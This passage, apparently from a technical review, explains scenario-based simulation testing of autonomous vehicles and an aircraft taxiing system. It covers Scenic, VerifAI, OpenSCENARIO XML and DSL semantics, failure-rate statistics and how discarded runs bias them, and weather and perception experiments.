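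The group varied three parameters. The light changed when the distance between the two cars fell to a threshold. The program drew this threshold uniformly between 10 and 30 m, and the crossing car's speed uniformly between 5 and 12 m/s. (The preprint gave the threshold's upper limit as 20 m, which the group later corrected.) The location was a random four-way intersection, and the same code ran on two CARLA maps, Town05 and Town03.

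The specification required the two cars to stay more than 5 m apart at all times. The group used VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, to run 2,000 simulations on each map and to calculate how strongly each run satisfied the rule. If $d(t)$ is the distance between the cars, this measure, the robustness, is

$$\rho = \min_t \,\big(d(t) - 5\big).$$

A run has a robustness of −2 if the smallest distance between the cars is 3 m, and 4 if it is 9 m. Robustness is useful in a search because it distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass, even though both satisfy the rule.

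The agent violated the rule, meaning that the cars came too close but did not necessarily collide, in about 21% of the runs on Town05 and 17% on Town03. Both figures cover only runs within ranges that the group chose. The distance at which the light changed had the greatest influence, and most violations occurred when that distance was between 15 and 25 m.

The agent failed most often at intersections with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m. In further tests at such intersections, both cars often merged into the same lane at the same time, whereas elsewhere one usually finished its manoeuvre before the other. The 4-point gap between the maps is probably not due to chance alone. If the runs were independent, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gap is roughly three times what random variation would typically produce. Testing on only one map would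 not have revealed that the result depended on the map.

### Testing a trajectory predictor

A planner needs predictions of where other cars will go, and many autonomous vehicles have a separate component that makes them. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tests one called LaneGCN. Uber's self-driving group trained this neural network on more than 300,000 recorded traffic situations, and it had won a forecasting competition. LaneGCN takes the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and produces six possible paths for one vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds.

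The group wrote a library of 25 Scenic programs based on two traffic datasets and American crash statistics, and tested LaneGCN on five of them. They ran each program 120 times in CARLA, with predictions starting at four points in the run. For each prediction they measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions, on average over the 1.5 seconds and at the end, and kept the lowest value among the six paths. They counted a prediction as a miss if all six paths ended more than 1 m from the actual position, and a run as a counterexample if it had a miss or an average error above 0.1 m.

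| Program | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Misses | Counterexamples | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ego waits for a crossing car, then turns right | 0.037 | 0.15 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.58 |
| 2. Ego turns left while a crossing car goes straight on | 0.044 | 0.19 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.54 |
| 3. A car overtakes the ego and returns to its lane | 0.081 | 0.39 | 3.4% | 24% | 0.45 |
| 4. An oncoming car turns left across the ego's path | 0.13 | 0.74 | 31% | 36% | 0.52 |
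| 5. Ego turns right while an oncoming car turns left into the same road | 0.19 | 1.1 | 49% | 51% | 0.56 |

LaneGCN missed in nearly half the runs of program 5 and in fewer than one in fifty of programs 1 and 2. Indaheng and colleagues speculate that the difference comes from the other car's path, which was fairly straight in the first three programs and a left turn across an intersection in the last two. The ego also turns in program 5, which may have made prediction harder because LaneGCN uses the movements of all the vehicles. The programs also differ in their starting distances, and the experiment doesn't separate the difficulty of predicting a curve from that of predicting how two drivers react to each other. Running the same left turn on an empty road would help distinguish the two.

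The counterexample rates depend heavily on the limits. In program 3, nearly all the counterexamples came from the limit of 0.1 m on the average error, which is very strict for a car on a road. On the other hand, keeping only the best of six paths overstates how useful the predictor would be to a planner, which has to act before it is clear which of the six is right.

VerifAI chose the parameters for these runs with a method that favours values already found to produce failures, so the rates aren't estimates for random draws either. The diversity column suggests that the effect was modest. Diversity here is twice the standard deviation of the sampled values divided by the width of their ranges, which would be 2/√12 ≈ 0.58 for uniform draws. Most of the figures in the column are close to that, although clusters at both ends of a range could give similar figures.

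LaneGCN did not affect what happened in these simulations, because a Scenic behaviour drove the ego. In four of the five programs, that behaviour braked when something came too close. A bad prediction therefore never led to a bad manoeuvre, and the experiment measured prediction errors but not their effect on safety. This setup also avoided a problem that arises when the system under test controls the ego.

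### When discarded runs change the environment

Suppose an engineer wants to test only close cut-ins and adds this line to the program:

```
require eventually (other.lane is ego.lane
                    and (distance from other to ego) < 20)
```

Whether a run meets this requirement depends on the system under test. In the earlier calculation, the distance between the cars' centres fell to about 17 m if the ego held its speed during the lane change, so Scenic would keep the run. If the ego braked early, the distance stayed above 20 m, and Scenic would discard the run.

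In an invented example, a system that brakes early collides in 40 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 4%. Its early braking keeps the distance above 20 m in 600 of the runs without a collision, and Scenic discards these. All 40 collisions remain, because the cars were certainly within 20 m when they hit each other. The reported rate is

$$\frac{40}{1000 - 600} = 10\%.$$

Suppose that a second system brakes late and collides in 60 of the same 1,000 runs. Scenic discards only 100 of this system's harmless runs, so its reported collision rate is 60/900, or 6.7%. The early-braking system therefore appears more dangerous, even though it collides less often. The engineer may not notice that runs were discarded, because Scenic replaces them with new ones. If the engineer requested 1,000 runs of the early-braking system, Scenic would simulate about 2,500 and return 1,000, about 100 of them with collisions.

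The requirement on the time to collision in the static cut-in program also discarded runs, but it used only the opening scene, so every system faced the same distribution. A requirement on the whole run is different. Let x be all the random choices in the environment, $f_S(x)$ the trace that results when system S drives the ego, and R the requirement. The distribution of x among the accepted runs is

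$$p_S(x \mid R) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) \text{ satisfies } R\}}{\Pr\big(f_S(x) \text{ satisfies } R\big)}.$$

Because S appears on the right-hand side, two systems tested with the same program can face different environments. This happens because discarding runs changes which drivers and starting positions remain in the sample. Agents reacting to the ego is a separate effect, since a driver who brakes because the ego braked is following a fixed policy that is the same for every system.

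In an example Scenic program from Indaheng and colleagues, a badly parked car waits until the ego car is close and then pulls into the ego's lane. The program requires the two cars to be in the same lane at some point. If a cautious system stopped the ego before it came close enough, the parked car would never move and Scenic would discard the run. This program wasn't one of the five in the LaneGCN test.

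Discarding runs can also hide failures. Suppose that in 30 of the 40 collisions the ego pushes the other car off the road, and that the other car's behaviour has an invariant requiring it to stay on the road. Unless the program catches the violation with an `except` clause or ends the run at the moment of impact, Scenic discards all 30 runs. If it keeps the other 970, the reported collision rate falls from 4% to 10/970, or about 1%.

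The simplest way to avoid the problem is to put requirements only on the opening scene and use behaviours to cause the event of interest. An engineer who wants closer cut-ins can get more of them by reducing the trigger distance, without discarding any runs. Some systems will still avoid a close encounter by braking early, and those runs should count in their favour.

To find runs with a close cut-in, the engineer can have the program record the distance at each step and sort the runs afterwards. OpenSCENARIO supports this with monitors, which ASAM's *Monitors* describes as true-or-false variables that a scenario can set when something goes wrong in the execution or when the run reaches a required state. An OpenSCENARIO monitor labels the run, whereas a failed requirement in a Scenic monitor discards it.

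With labels, the engineer can report both figures for the early-braking system: close cut-ins occurred in 40% of runs, and 10% of those ended in a collision. Multiplying the two gives the overall collision rate of 4%. The 10% is a valid measure of how the system copes once a cut-in is close, but it doesn't reflect how well the system prevents close cut-ins.

To compare systems, the engineer can generate the scenes once and run each system on the same set. Random choices inside behaviours would still differ between runs, so it helps to sample values such as the trigger distance when generating the scene and pass them to the behaviour. If runs were discarded without recording their outcomes, the number discarded still limits the possible error. With 40 collisions among 400 accepted runs and 600 discarded runs, the collision rate over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4% to 64%.

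## How ASAM OpenSCENARIO describes scenarios

ASAM publishes two of the car industry's standards for writing scenarios, both under the name OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format for specifying the actions vehicles perform and the conditions that trigger them. OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is a programming language in which an engineer describes what should happen and a tool determines how to make it happen.

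ASAM first treated the two as versions 1.x and 2.x of a single standard. When it released version 2.0.0 on 20 July 2022, ASAM (2022) planned to merge them by the end of 2024 into one standard based on the new language. It later split them into separate standards. According to ASAM's *5 Backward compatibility*, the split was meant to prevent confusion, and ASAM does not directly support converting scenarios from one standard to the other. ASAM (2026) released the current version of the DSL, 2.2.0, on 19 March 2026.

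People in the field usually trace the DSL to M-SDL, an earlier scenario language from the test-software company Foretellix. ASAM names Foretellix among the DSL's 26 authors, along with BMW, Bosch and Volvo, but its page on the standard doesn't mention M-SDL. ASAM lists the same 26 organisations as authors for the XML format, so the list doesn't show who contributed what.

Other groups have developed their own languages. GeoScenario2, from the University of Waterloo, is based on XML and builds on the OpenStreetMap format. Paracosm is a language for writing test cases with parameters. In *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, Gamage and Gamage (2026) write that languages such as Paracosm, Scenic and GeoScenario often lack standardised semantics.

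### The XML storyboard

The current version of the XML format is 1.4.0, which ASAM (2026) released on 19 May 2026. A scenario in this format is a storyboard. According to ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities*, it begins with an `Init` element that gives every vehicle its starting position and speed, and it can end with a stop trigger. The stories in between consist of acts, each of which starts when a condition holds, such as one car coming within a certain distance of another. Acts contain events, which determine when actions such as a change of speed or lane happen.

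In ASAM's worked example *11.1 Cut-in*, the ego drives in the rightmost lane at 100 km/h, with another car 84 m ahead at the same speed. A third car starts 100 m behind the ego in the lane to the left, driving at 110 km/h. Once it is 20 m ahead of the ego, it cuts in along a prescribed trajectory.

The faster car has to gain 120 m at 10 km/h, or 2.8 m/s, which takes about 43 seconds. If the system under test slowed to 90 km/h at the start, the cut-in would begin after about 22 seconds. If it sped up to 115 km/h, the other car would never get far enough ahead to cut in. The system's behaviour therefore affects whether and when the cut-in begins, but not the path the other car then follows. A real driver might abandon the lane change on seeing the ego accelerate into the gap, but the simulated car continues unless the engineer writes another event for that case.

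ASAM cautions that the same file may produce different results in different simulators. Simulators can differ in their physics and in which parts of the format they support. For example, CARLA ScenarioRunner's *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists a condition on user-defined values as unsupported, so engineers have to rewrite scenarios that rely on that condition before running them in CARLA.

### Probabilities in the XML format

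Every parameter in an XML scenario file must have a default value, at least as of version 1.2.0, so the file alone describes one concrete scenario. An engineer can turn it into a logical scenario by adding a parameter distribution file, which overrides the defaults. For the cut-in, the central part of that file could look like this:

```
<ParameterValueDistribution>
  <ScenarioFile filepath="cut_in.xosc"/>
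  <Stochastic numberOfTestRuns="1000" randomSeed="7">
    <StochasticDistribution parameterName="gap">
      <UniformDistribution>
        <Range lowerLimit="5" upperLimit="40"/>
      </UniformDistribution>
    </StochasticDistribution>
    <StochasticDistribution parameterName="slower">
      <UniformDistribution>
        <Range lowerLimit="0" upperLimit="10"/>
      </UniformDistribution>
    </StochasticDistribution>
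  </Stochastic>
</ParameterValueDistribution>
```

ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* also provides normal, lognormal and Poisson distributions, histograms, and sets of values with a probability for each. An engineer can restrict most of these to a range, and tools can add their own distributions.

The format also has what ASAM calls deterministic distributions, which list values without probabilities. The tool runs every combination of the listed values, so an engineer can use these distributions to specify the 88 cut-in tests listed earlier.

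The XML format is thus probabilistic, but a tool replaces all parameters with their values when it loads the scenario. A distribution file can therefore make one driver brake harder than another, but it can't make a driver's braking vary from moment to moment, whereas a Scenic behaviour can.

The other restriction is that every stochastic distribution applies to one parameter and is independent of the rest. The joint density of the gap g and the speed difference v is always

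$$p(g, v) = p_1(g)\,p_2(v).$$

In real traffic, drivers who are much slower than the car behind may leave more room when they pull out. The product does not capture this dependence, even if both $p_1$ and $p_2$ match the traffic data perfectly, and would then produce too many of the most dangerous cut-ins, those with a small gap and a large speed difference. One workaround, which the format allows, is to draw pairs of values in another program and list them in the file as complete value sets. The probability model is then in the other program, and the file contains only a sample from it.

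The standard also offered no way to specify a random mix of vehicles and drivers, so Eclipse openPASS, an open-source simulation platform, uses its own file of agent profiles. Reproducing a result from openPASS requires that file too.

A distribution file can include a random seed, but the standard's section on distributions does not specify a random number generator. Two tools with different generators can therefore draw different values from the same seed. Over many runs, the frequencies should still agree because the file fixes the distributions.

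### The cut-in in the DSL

In the DSL, the engineer describes the cut-in by stating conditions that the cars must satisfy:

```
import osc.standard

scenario cut_in:
    ego: vehicle
    other: vehicle

    do parallel(overlap: equal):
        ego.drive() with:
            speed(108kph, at: start)
        serial:
            approach: other.drive(duration: [1s..10s]) with:
                lane(side_of: ego, side: right)
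            change_lane: other.drive(duration: [1s..4s]) with:
                lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
                position([5m..40m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
                speed([0kph..36kph], slower_than: ego, at: end)
```

The `parallel` block makes the ego drive while the other car goes through two phases in sequence. In the `approach` phase, the other car stays in the lane to the ego's right. By the end of the `change_lane` phase, it must be in the ego's lane, 5 to 40 m ahead and up to 36 km/h (10 m/s) slower. The phase names are labels, which ASAM's *9.1 Writing reusable scenarios* recommends so that other files can refer to a phase and adjust it.

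Unlike the Scenic program, this one doesn't specify a map. ASAM advises engineers to describe the road as loosely as possible so that the scenario can take place in many locations. Tools may pick one of these locations at random.

The larger difference is who decides how the other car drives. In the dynamic Scenic program, the engineer wrote the steps of the lane change, and those steps determined the final gap. In the DSL, the engineer sets the final gap, and the tool has to find a trigger distance and a speed that produce it. To do this, the tool has to predict what the system under test will do. Suppose the tool plans a 6 m gap assuming that the ego holds its speed, but the ego accelerates at 1 m/s² during a lane change of 1.5 seconds. The ego then travels 1.1 m further than planned, and the gap shrinks to 4.9 m, just short of the required 5 m.

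ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, the chapter that defines the meaning of programs in version 2.0.0, deals with such cases through the idea of accepted traces. A DSL program stands for the set of all traces that satisfy it. Let $\tau[t_0, t_1)$ be the part of a trace from time $t_0$ up to $t_1$, and let A and B be two pieces of behaviour. Leaving aside limits on duration, the composition operators work as follows:

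- `serial` accepts $\tau[t_0, t_1)$ if there is a time $t'$ in between such that A accepts $\tau[t_0, t')$ and B accepts $\tau[t', t_1)$.
- `one_of` accepts it if A or B, or both, accept it.
- `parallel` with the option `equal` accepts it if both A and B accept it. By default, A and B have to start together but can end at different times, and other options only require that they overlap.

These definitions allow behavior that an engineer may not expect. In ASAM's example, a car starts from a standstill and reaches 10 km/h at the end of its first phase. In between, it may drive faster than 10 km/h or roll backwards, because the program constrains only the start and end of the phase.

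The cut-in program has a similar loophole. The condition `lane(same_as: ego, at: end)` also holds if the other car stays in its lane and the ego moves into that lane behind it. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, found the same loophole in an overtaking scenario. Their tool produced a run in which the slower car changed lanes, and all the conditions held although no car had overtaken in the usual sense. They see such results partly as a benefit, since a tool that explores everything the text permits can find situations the scenario's author hadn't thought of. They closed this loophole by requiring the slower car to stay in its lane.

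That repair is riskier for a car that carries the system under test. If the cut-in program required the ego to stay in its lane, it would reject every run in which the system swerved to avoid a collision. It is safer to specify the other car's lanes by number, for example lane 1 at the start of the phase and lane 0 at the end, and to leave the ego unconstrained.

A rejected trace lies outside the scenario and doesn't count as a failed test, because ASAM applies pass/fail criteria only to accepted traces. ASAM notes that the vehicle under test can cause a rejection, since the test tool does not control it. In the cut-in, suppose the other car holds 25 m/s and its lane change takes 1.5 seconds, while the ego starts at 30 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² throughout. The ego ends up at 22.5 m/s, slower than the other car, so the last line of the program rejects the run. If the ego hadn't braked, the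 program would have accepted it. Scenic's requirements on whole runs create the same bias, and the same remedy works here. If the conditions on distance and speed apply at the start of the lane change, the system's reaction to it can't cause a rejection.

A tool could also keep the run inside the scenario by slowing the other car further. The simulated driver would then brake harder because the ego had braked, which few real drivers do when pulling in front of someone.

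### Sets without frequencies

The expression `[5m..40m]` limits a value to between 5 m and 40 m. Unlike Scenic's `Range(5, 40)`, it does not make the values in that range equally likely. According to ASAM's *7.4 Expressions*, a range can appear only in a few places, such as the arguments of an action or after the word `in`, and a program cannot store it as a value and reuse it.

According to ASAM's *7.1 Introduction*, the DSL allows parameters to be randomised within their limits, but without a distribution this doesn't determine how often each value occurs. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) to version 2.2.0 states that the DSL has no built-in distribution function for parameter values. Engineers can supply one through an external method, which is a function written in another language such as C++.

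One example in ASAM's *Annex C* constrains the ego's speed to equal a value drawn from an external normal distribution, and another gives cars, trucks and motorcycles the weights 30, 30 and 40. The annex is informative, so tools can conform to the standard without following it. It also doesn't specify what happens when a drawn value breaks another constraint. If an external function returns a gap of 3 m and the program requires at least 5 m, a tool could draw again, which changes the distribution, or report that the constraints conflict. Scenic's semantics, by contrast, discards every such run.

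Even with external distributions for the gap and the speed difference, most of the trace is still unspecified. The other car can cross the lane marking in one second or in four, smoothly or with a pause halfway, and the program assigns no probability to any of these possibilities. In version 2.0.0, ASAM deliberately leaves the choice to the tool. The standard defines which traces a program accepts but not how to generate them, because some users need a single example, some need a representative variety, and others need to reach a coverage goal quickly.

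By itself, then, a DSL program is an environment model that defines a set of scenarios but no distribution over them. Two tools that conform to the standard can therefore report very different failure rates for the same system. The system in the earlier example collides whenever the time to collision is under 2 seconds. A tool that draws the gap and the speed difference uniformly and independently finds collisions in 16% of runs. A tool that tries only the extremes, on the theory that faults tend to show up there, has four combinations to try. The system fails in one of them, a gap of 5 m with a speed difference of 10 m/s, so the reported rate is 25%. A tool that finds one solution and returns slight variations of it might report 0% or 100%.

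Some results from one tool also apply to the other. An accepted trace in which the system collides is a counterexample whichever tool found it, although a different simulator may not reproduce the collision. A proof that covers every accepted trace also holds for any tool. A failure rate, however, depends on the program, the tool and the settings together. If a tool's developers publish the probabilities with which it picks values, engineers can reweight its results to match another distribution. They cannot do this for the tool that tries only extremes, because it never runs intermediate values such as a gap of 12 m.

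The practical solution is to publish the results together with the concrete scenarios that the tool generated. Another team can then repeat the same tests, although the files don't show how often those situations occur on the road. ASAM mentions generating concrete XML scenarios from abstract DSL programs as one reason to keep the two standards aligned.

| | Scenic 3 | OpenSCENARIO XML | OpenSCENARIO DSL |
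|---|---|---|---|
| What a program or file defines by itself | A distribution over scenes and agents' policies | One concrete scenario | A set of accepted traces |
| A gap of 5 to 40 m | Uniform unless the engineer chooses otherwise | Uniform, another distribution or fixed steps, in a separate file | Any value in the range, with no frequency |
| Dependence between gap and speed difference | Through expressions and requirements | Through lists of complete value sets | Through constraints, without frequencies |
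| How the other car drives | A behaviour that the engineer writes | Triggers, actions and trajectories | Whatever the tool finds that satisfies the constraints |
| If the expected event never happens | Scenic discards the run only if a requirement demands the event | The run continues until a stop condition | The trace is outside the scenario |

### From DSL text to a simulation

CARLA's own tools have long supported only part of the DSL. In 2026, two research groups published software that runs DSL programs, using nearly opposite approaches.

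Gamage and Gamage wrote a compiler for version 2.1 that works in three stages:

1. A parser turns the text into a tree that represents its grammatical structure.
2. The compiler goes through the tree twice. On the first pass it collects the names of all actors, actions and variables, and on the second it links each name to its definition and checks the types.
3. It builds a behaviour tree, a structure that decides at each time step which actions are active. A `serial` block becomes a sequence and a `parallel` block becomes a set of simultaneous branches. The compiler matches each DSL action with a piece of Python code that controls a vehicle in CARLA.

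Before the run starts, the software also places the vehicles according to all conditions marked `at: start`. During the run, it recalculates quantities such as relative speeds.

The compiler supports actions for driving, speed, acceleration and lane changes, as well as weather, traffic lights and events that let one vehicle wait for another. Gamage and Gamage call it fully compliant with version 2.1 but list gaps, including pedestrians' intentions, right of way at intersections and probabilistic weather. They expect the Python code to slow down in dense traffic.

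They demonstrate the compiler with one scenario chosen from a larger set. A heavy lorry starts 5 m behind the ego in the lane to its right. It accelerates until it is 10 m ahead, cuts in and slows down. The ego changes lanes and flashes its headlights, and both vehicles stop before an obstacle. They say the run followed the script and show pictures of the starting positions, the ego's lane change and the final stop, but they do not report how many runs they made or how often runs matched their descriptions. The ego also followed the script, so there was no independent driving system that could have disrupted the plan.

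In the code for this scenario, all the conditions on position and lane apply at the start, and the lorry's manoeuvres begin when particular events occur, much as in an XML storyboard. The code has no condition such as `position([5m..40m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)`, which would require the software to plan ahead. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the compiler could produce the cut-in described earlier.

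The compiler also handles `one_of` differently from ASAM's definition in version 2.0.0. The program uses a `one_of` block with two branches to get the lorry ahead of the ego. In one, the lorry drives fast, and in the other, it waits until it is 10 m ahead. The compiler runs both and ends the block as soon as either finishes, so the lorry reliably gets ahead before it changes lanes. ASAM's definition requires a trace to satisfy only one branch, so another tool could let the lorry drive fast for two seconds, ignore the waiting branch and start the lane change while the lorry was still beside the ego.

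RoadLogic, the tool by Bartocci and colleagues, follows ASAM's definition of `one_of` and plans ahead. It supports a fragment of the DSL: driving actions with conditions at the start and end of each phase, combined through `serial`, `parallel` and `one_of`. It doesn't support events, and it handles only motorway-like roads. RoadLogic first translates the program into an automaton, a diagram of stages with a condition on each step from one stage to the next. In the overtaking scenario, the car has to start behind another car, move to a lane on that car's left, get ahead of it and end up in the same lane again.

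Next, RoadLogic looks for a rough plan using answer set programming. In this method, the programmer writes facts and logical rules, and a solver finds combinations that satisfy them all. To make this possible, RoadLogic divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, every vehicle can change its speed by a whole number of cells per step and move by at most one lane. If the solver finds no plan with the current number of steps, RoadLogic adds a step and tries again.

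The result is a list of cells that each vehicle has to reach by certain times. In the CommonRoad simulation environment, the motion planner FrenetiX turns this list into smooth trajectories that obey the physics of a car. A monitor then compares the recorded trace with the automaton. If the trace doesn't match, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues tested seven programs, including car following, a lane change, avoiding a parked car and four forms of overtaking. In the basic setup they generated 10 simulations of each, usually within minutes per program, and all 70 matched their descriptions. RoadLogic discards runs that don't match, so this result doesn't show how often the first attempt succeeded.

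The 10 simulations of each program were also very similar. For each pair of runs, the group divided the number of road cells that vehicles occupied in both runs by the number they occupied in either. The solver searches depth-first and tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one, so most runs began in nearly the same way. The tool therefore satisfied the description but sampled only a small part of the scenarios it allows.

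The group then drew values such as the starting distances at random and generated 50 simulations per program. The runs became much more varied, but RoadLogic no longer succeeded every time: some simulations violated the description, and in other cases the software ran out of time. Timeouts were most common for the version of overtaking that required the slower car to keep its lane, since this version needs a long plan with two lane changes. Part of the original success rate had therefore come from letting the solver choose convenient values.

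RoadLogic's rules also add assumptions that are not in the DSL program. Every vehicle starts from a standstill, because the simulators work that way, and may not stop again. The plans contain no collisions. In the cut-in, both cars would have to accelerate to motorway speed first, and the solver would never plan a lane change that ended in a crash. FrenetiX drove all the vehicles in the tests and tries to avoid collisions, so the results don't show how often runs would match their descriptions if an independent system were driving. Bartocci and colleagues ask which assumptions belong in the DSL program and which a tool can apply to all scenarios. Anyone who uses RoadLogic's output as evidence needs both the program and these rules to know what environment the system faced.

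### Moving Scenic programs to another simulator

Scenic avoids the planning problem because its programs contain the agents' behaviour, but they still depend on maps and simulators. Ito and Azumi built *VAST* to run Scenic 3.0 programs on AWSIM, with Autoware driving the ego vehicle. Autoware's existing test framework accepted OpenSCENARIO XML files but not Scenic programs.

Scenic reads road maps in the OpenDRIVE format, while AWSIM and Autoware use Lanelet2. VAST therefore converts the lane boundaries of a Lanelet2 map into the regions that Scenic programs refer to, such as roads, intersections and crossings, and into the field `roadDirection`. Scenic and the test framework also used separate clocks, so VAST advances the simulation by one step only after Scenic has sent its actions.

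Ito and Azumi tested the setup at an intersection where buildings hide the crossing traffic. They ran two programs 25 times each. In the first, the other car started anywhere along its approach road after a random delay. In the second, it started near the intersection and set off when the ego came close. Dangerously close encounters occurred in 40% of runs with the first program and 80% with the second. This shows that the constraints still had their intended effect in the new simulator. The difference came from the test distribution, so it doesn't mean that Autoware drove any worse in the second program.

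They also ran 50 simulations with and 50 without a live map that gave Autoware the positions of hidden vehicles. The collision rate was 78% without the map and 40% with it. However, the map had no delays or sensor errors, and the cars in the program never yielded. In several of the remaining collisions, Autoware slowed down for a distant car shown on the map, and a nearer car that did not yield then hit Autoware's car from the side.

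Generating a scene took less than 0.1 seconds even with 16 other vehicles, but running the simulation took 100 to 160 seconds on average. VAST also had to restart AWSIM and Autoware between scenarios. Autoware doesn't behave identically each time, so two runs of the same scene can produce different traces. If engineers move a Scenic program to a new simulator, it keeps its distribution over opening scenes as long as the maps match, but they have to measure the failure rate again.

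## Weather, light and sensor errors

The system under test locates other cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Rain, darkness or a dirty lens can make these measurements wrong. An environment model can represent these errors in two ways. The program can set the weather, the time of day and the camera's position, and a simulator then renders the images or other sensor data for the perception software to process. Alternatively, the program can add random errors to the cars' true positions and pass the result straight to the planner, without rendering.

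### Setting the weather

A Scenic program sets the time and weather with a `param` statement:

```
param time = 0, weather = 'RAIN'
```

In the Berkeley group's world model for Grand Theft Auto V, an engineer can set the weather to `'RAIN'` and the time to midnight, or draw either value from a distribution. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, Scenic assigns no meaning to these global parameters and only includes their values in the generated scene. The simulator determines what `'RAIN'` looks like.

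Simulators represent weather differently. Grand Theft Auto V has 14 weather types, while CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* defines cloudiness on a scale from 0 to 100. The *carla 0.14.1* documentation on Docs.rs also lists separate values for precipitation, precipitation deposits and wetness. A program can therefore combine a downpour with a dry road, and Scenic has no rule against it.

The distribution over parameter values can also differ from the distribution over rendered images. The flight simulator X-Plane specifies rain as a percentage. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) report in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* that X-Plane seemed to render rain only from about 25% upwards. If a program sampled the percentage uniformly between 0 and 100, about a quarter of the scenes meant to be rainy would look dry.

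OpenSCENARIO mostly uses physical units. In the XML format, ASAM's *Class Weather* includes wind, temperature, the sun's position and intensity, visual range in fog, and cloud cover in eighths of the sky. ASAM's *Class Precipitation* gives rain and snow in millimetres per hour and marks an older scale from 0 to 1 as deprecated. OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.1.0 has similar settings. If the engineer states the date, time and place, ASAM's *8.10 Environment actors* requires the tool to calculate the positions of the sun and moon and update them during the run. A scenario set at noon therefore can't have a low evening sun unless the engineer overrides the calculation.

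Physical units help only if the simulator uses them. According to documentation hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, one OpenSCENARIO engine ignores road condition, cloud cover, wind and precipitation type. It therefore treats rain and snow of equal intensity the same way, and a setting for an icy road has no effect.

Some detail can also disappear between the scenario file and the sensor model. Many simulators pass this information on through the Open Simulation Interface (OSI), a standard for messages between simulators, sensor models and driving software. ASAM (2024) released version 3.7.0 on 3 July 2024. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::EnvironmentalConditions Struct Reference* sorts weather into classes, such as heavy rain (8.1 to 34 mm per hour) and thick fog (visibility of 50 to 200 m). It defines visibility as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. In uniform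 fog with visibility V, the share of light left after a distance d is

$$0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

Fog lets through 14% of the light from a car's tail lights 40 m away when the visibility is 60 m, and 53% when it is 190 m. Both cases are classed as thick fog, so a sensor model given only the class can't distinguish them.

*Environmental conditions* (Eclipse Foundation, 2020), by the developers of openPASS, notes that the interpretation of weather differs between OpenSCENARIO and OSI. At the time, openPASS could vary the weather at random, but its values overwrote those in the OpenSCENARIO file, so anyone who published only that file with their results would have reported the wrong weather.

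### Detecting cars in rendered images

The first published experiments with Scenic tested perception on rendered images. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in a picture, on 4,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V. Each image showed one to four cars under varied weather and light. They then generated separate test sets for good and bad conditions.

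| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General scenes | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of cars that it finds. On rainy nights the network found nearly as many cars as usual but drew about 37 wrong boxes for every 100 correct ones, compared with about 17 at noon. A planner that relied on these boxes might brake for cars that aren't there. The group suspected that the training set had too few rainy nights, since rain was less likely than sunshine in the default distribution. Because the time and the weather changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in precision came from each.

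In another experiment, the group started with 5,000 training images from an existing dataset, which were screenshots taken while the game's own software drove around. A network trained on these did poorly when one car partly hid another, so the group wrote a short Scenic program for such scenes and replaced 250 of the training images (5%) with its output. Over eight training runs with different random selections, average precision on partly hidden cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%. Precision on the original kind of image barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.1%.

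The results varied between training runs by ±6.1 points before the change and ±3.2 after. If these figures are standard deviations, the gain is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Recall on the same images rose by only 1.6 points, which chance could easily explain.

The group also used Scenic to investigate why SqueezeDet had labelled one car in an image as three. They varied one aspect of the scene at a time and generated 150 images for each variation. Precision stayed at about 50% when the background changed but rose to 80% when the car's model and colour changed. Further variations showed that the car's closeness to the camera and its angle also mattered. Replacing a tenth of the training set with images of close cars raised precision on general scenes from 82.9% to 87.4%, although recall fell by about a point. Cropping, flipping and blurring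 the original image, a standard way to produce more training data, lowered precision to 78.7%.

All the test images came from the same game as the Scenic training images, so the figures apply to that game's graphics. The results also date from the early years of the language, and SqueezeDet's accuracy does not indicate what current detectors can do. The experiments are more useful as an example of a method that lets an engineer change one feature of a scene while holding the others fixed.

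### An aircraft that follows a painted line

A wrong bounding box in one image may do no harm if the box in the next image is correct, so engineers have to let the system act on its perception errors to find out whether they affect safety. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers using these estimates.

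Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they didn't know where the training data might have gaps. They wrote a Scenic program with six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its offset from the centreline, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The program drew the time uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. With probability 2/3 there was no rain and any of six cloud types could occur. Otherwise the program drew the amount of rain between 25% and 100% and chose only among cloud types that can produce rain.

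The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, and X-Plane simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. If CTE is the distance from the centreline in metres, the specification was

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(\mathrm{CTE} \le 1.5).$$

The specification requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the runway centerline within 10 seconds and then stay there. VerifAI monitored more than 4,000 random runs. TaxiNet met the specification in only 55.2% of them, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

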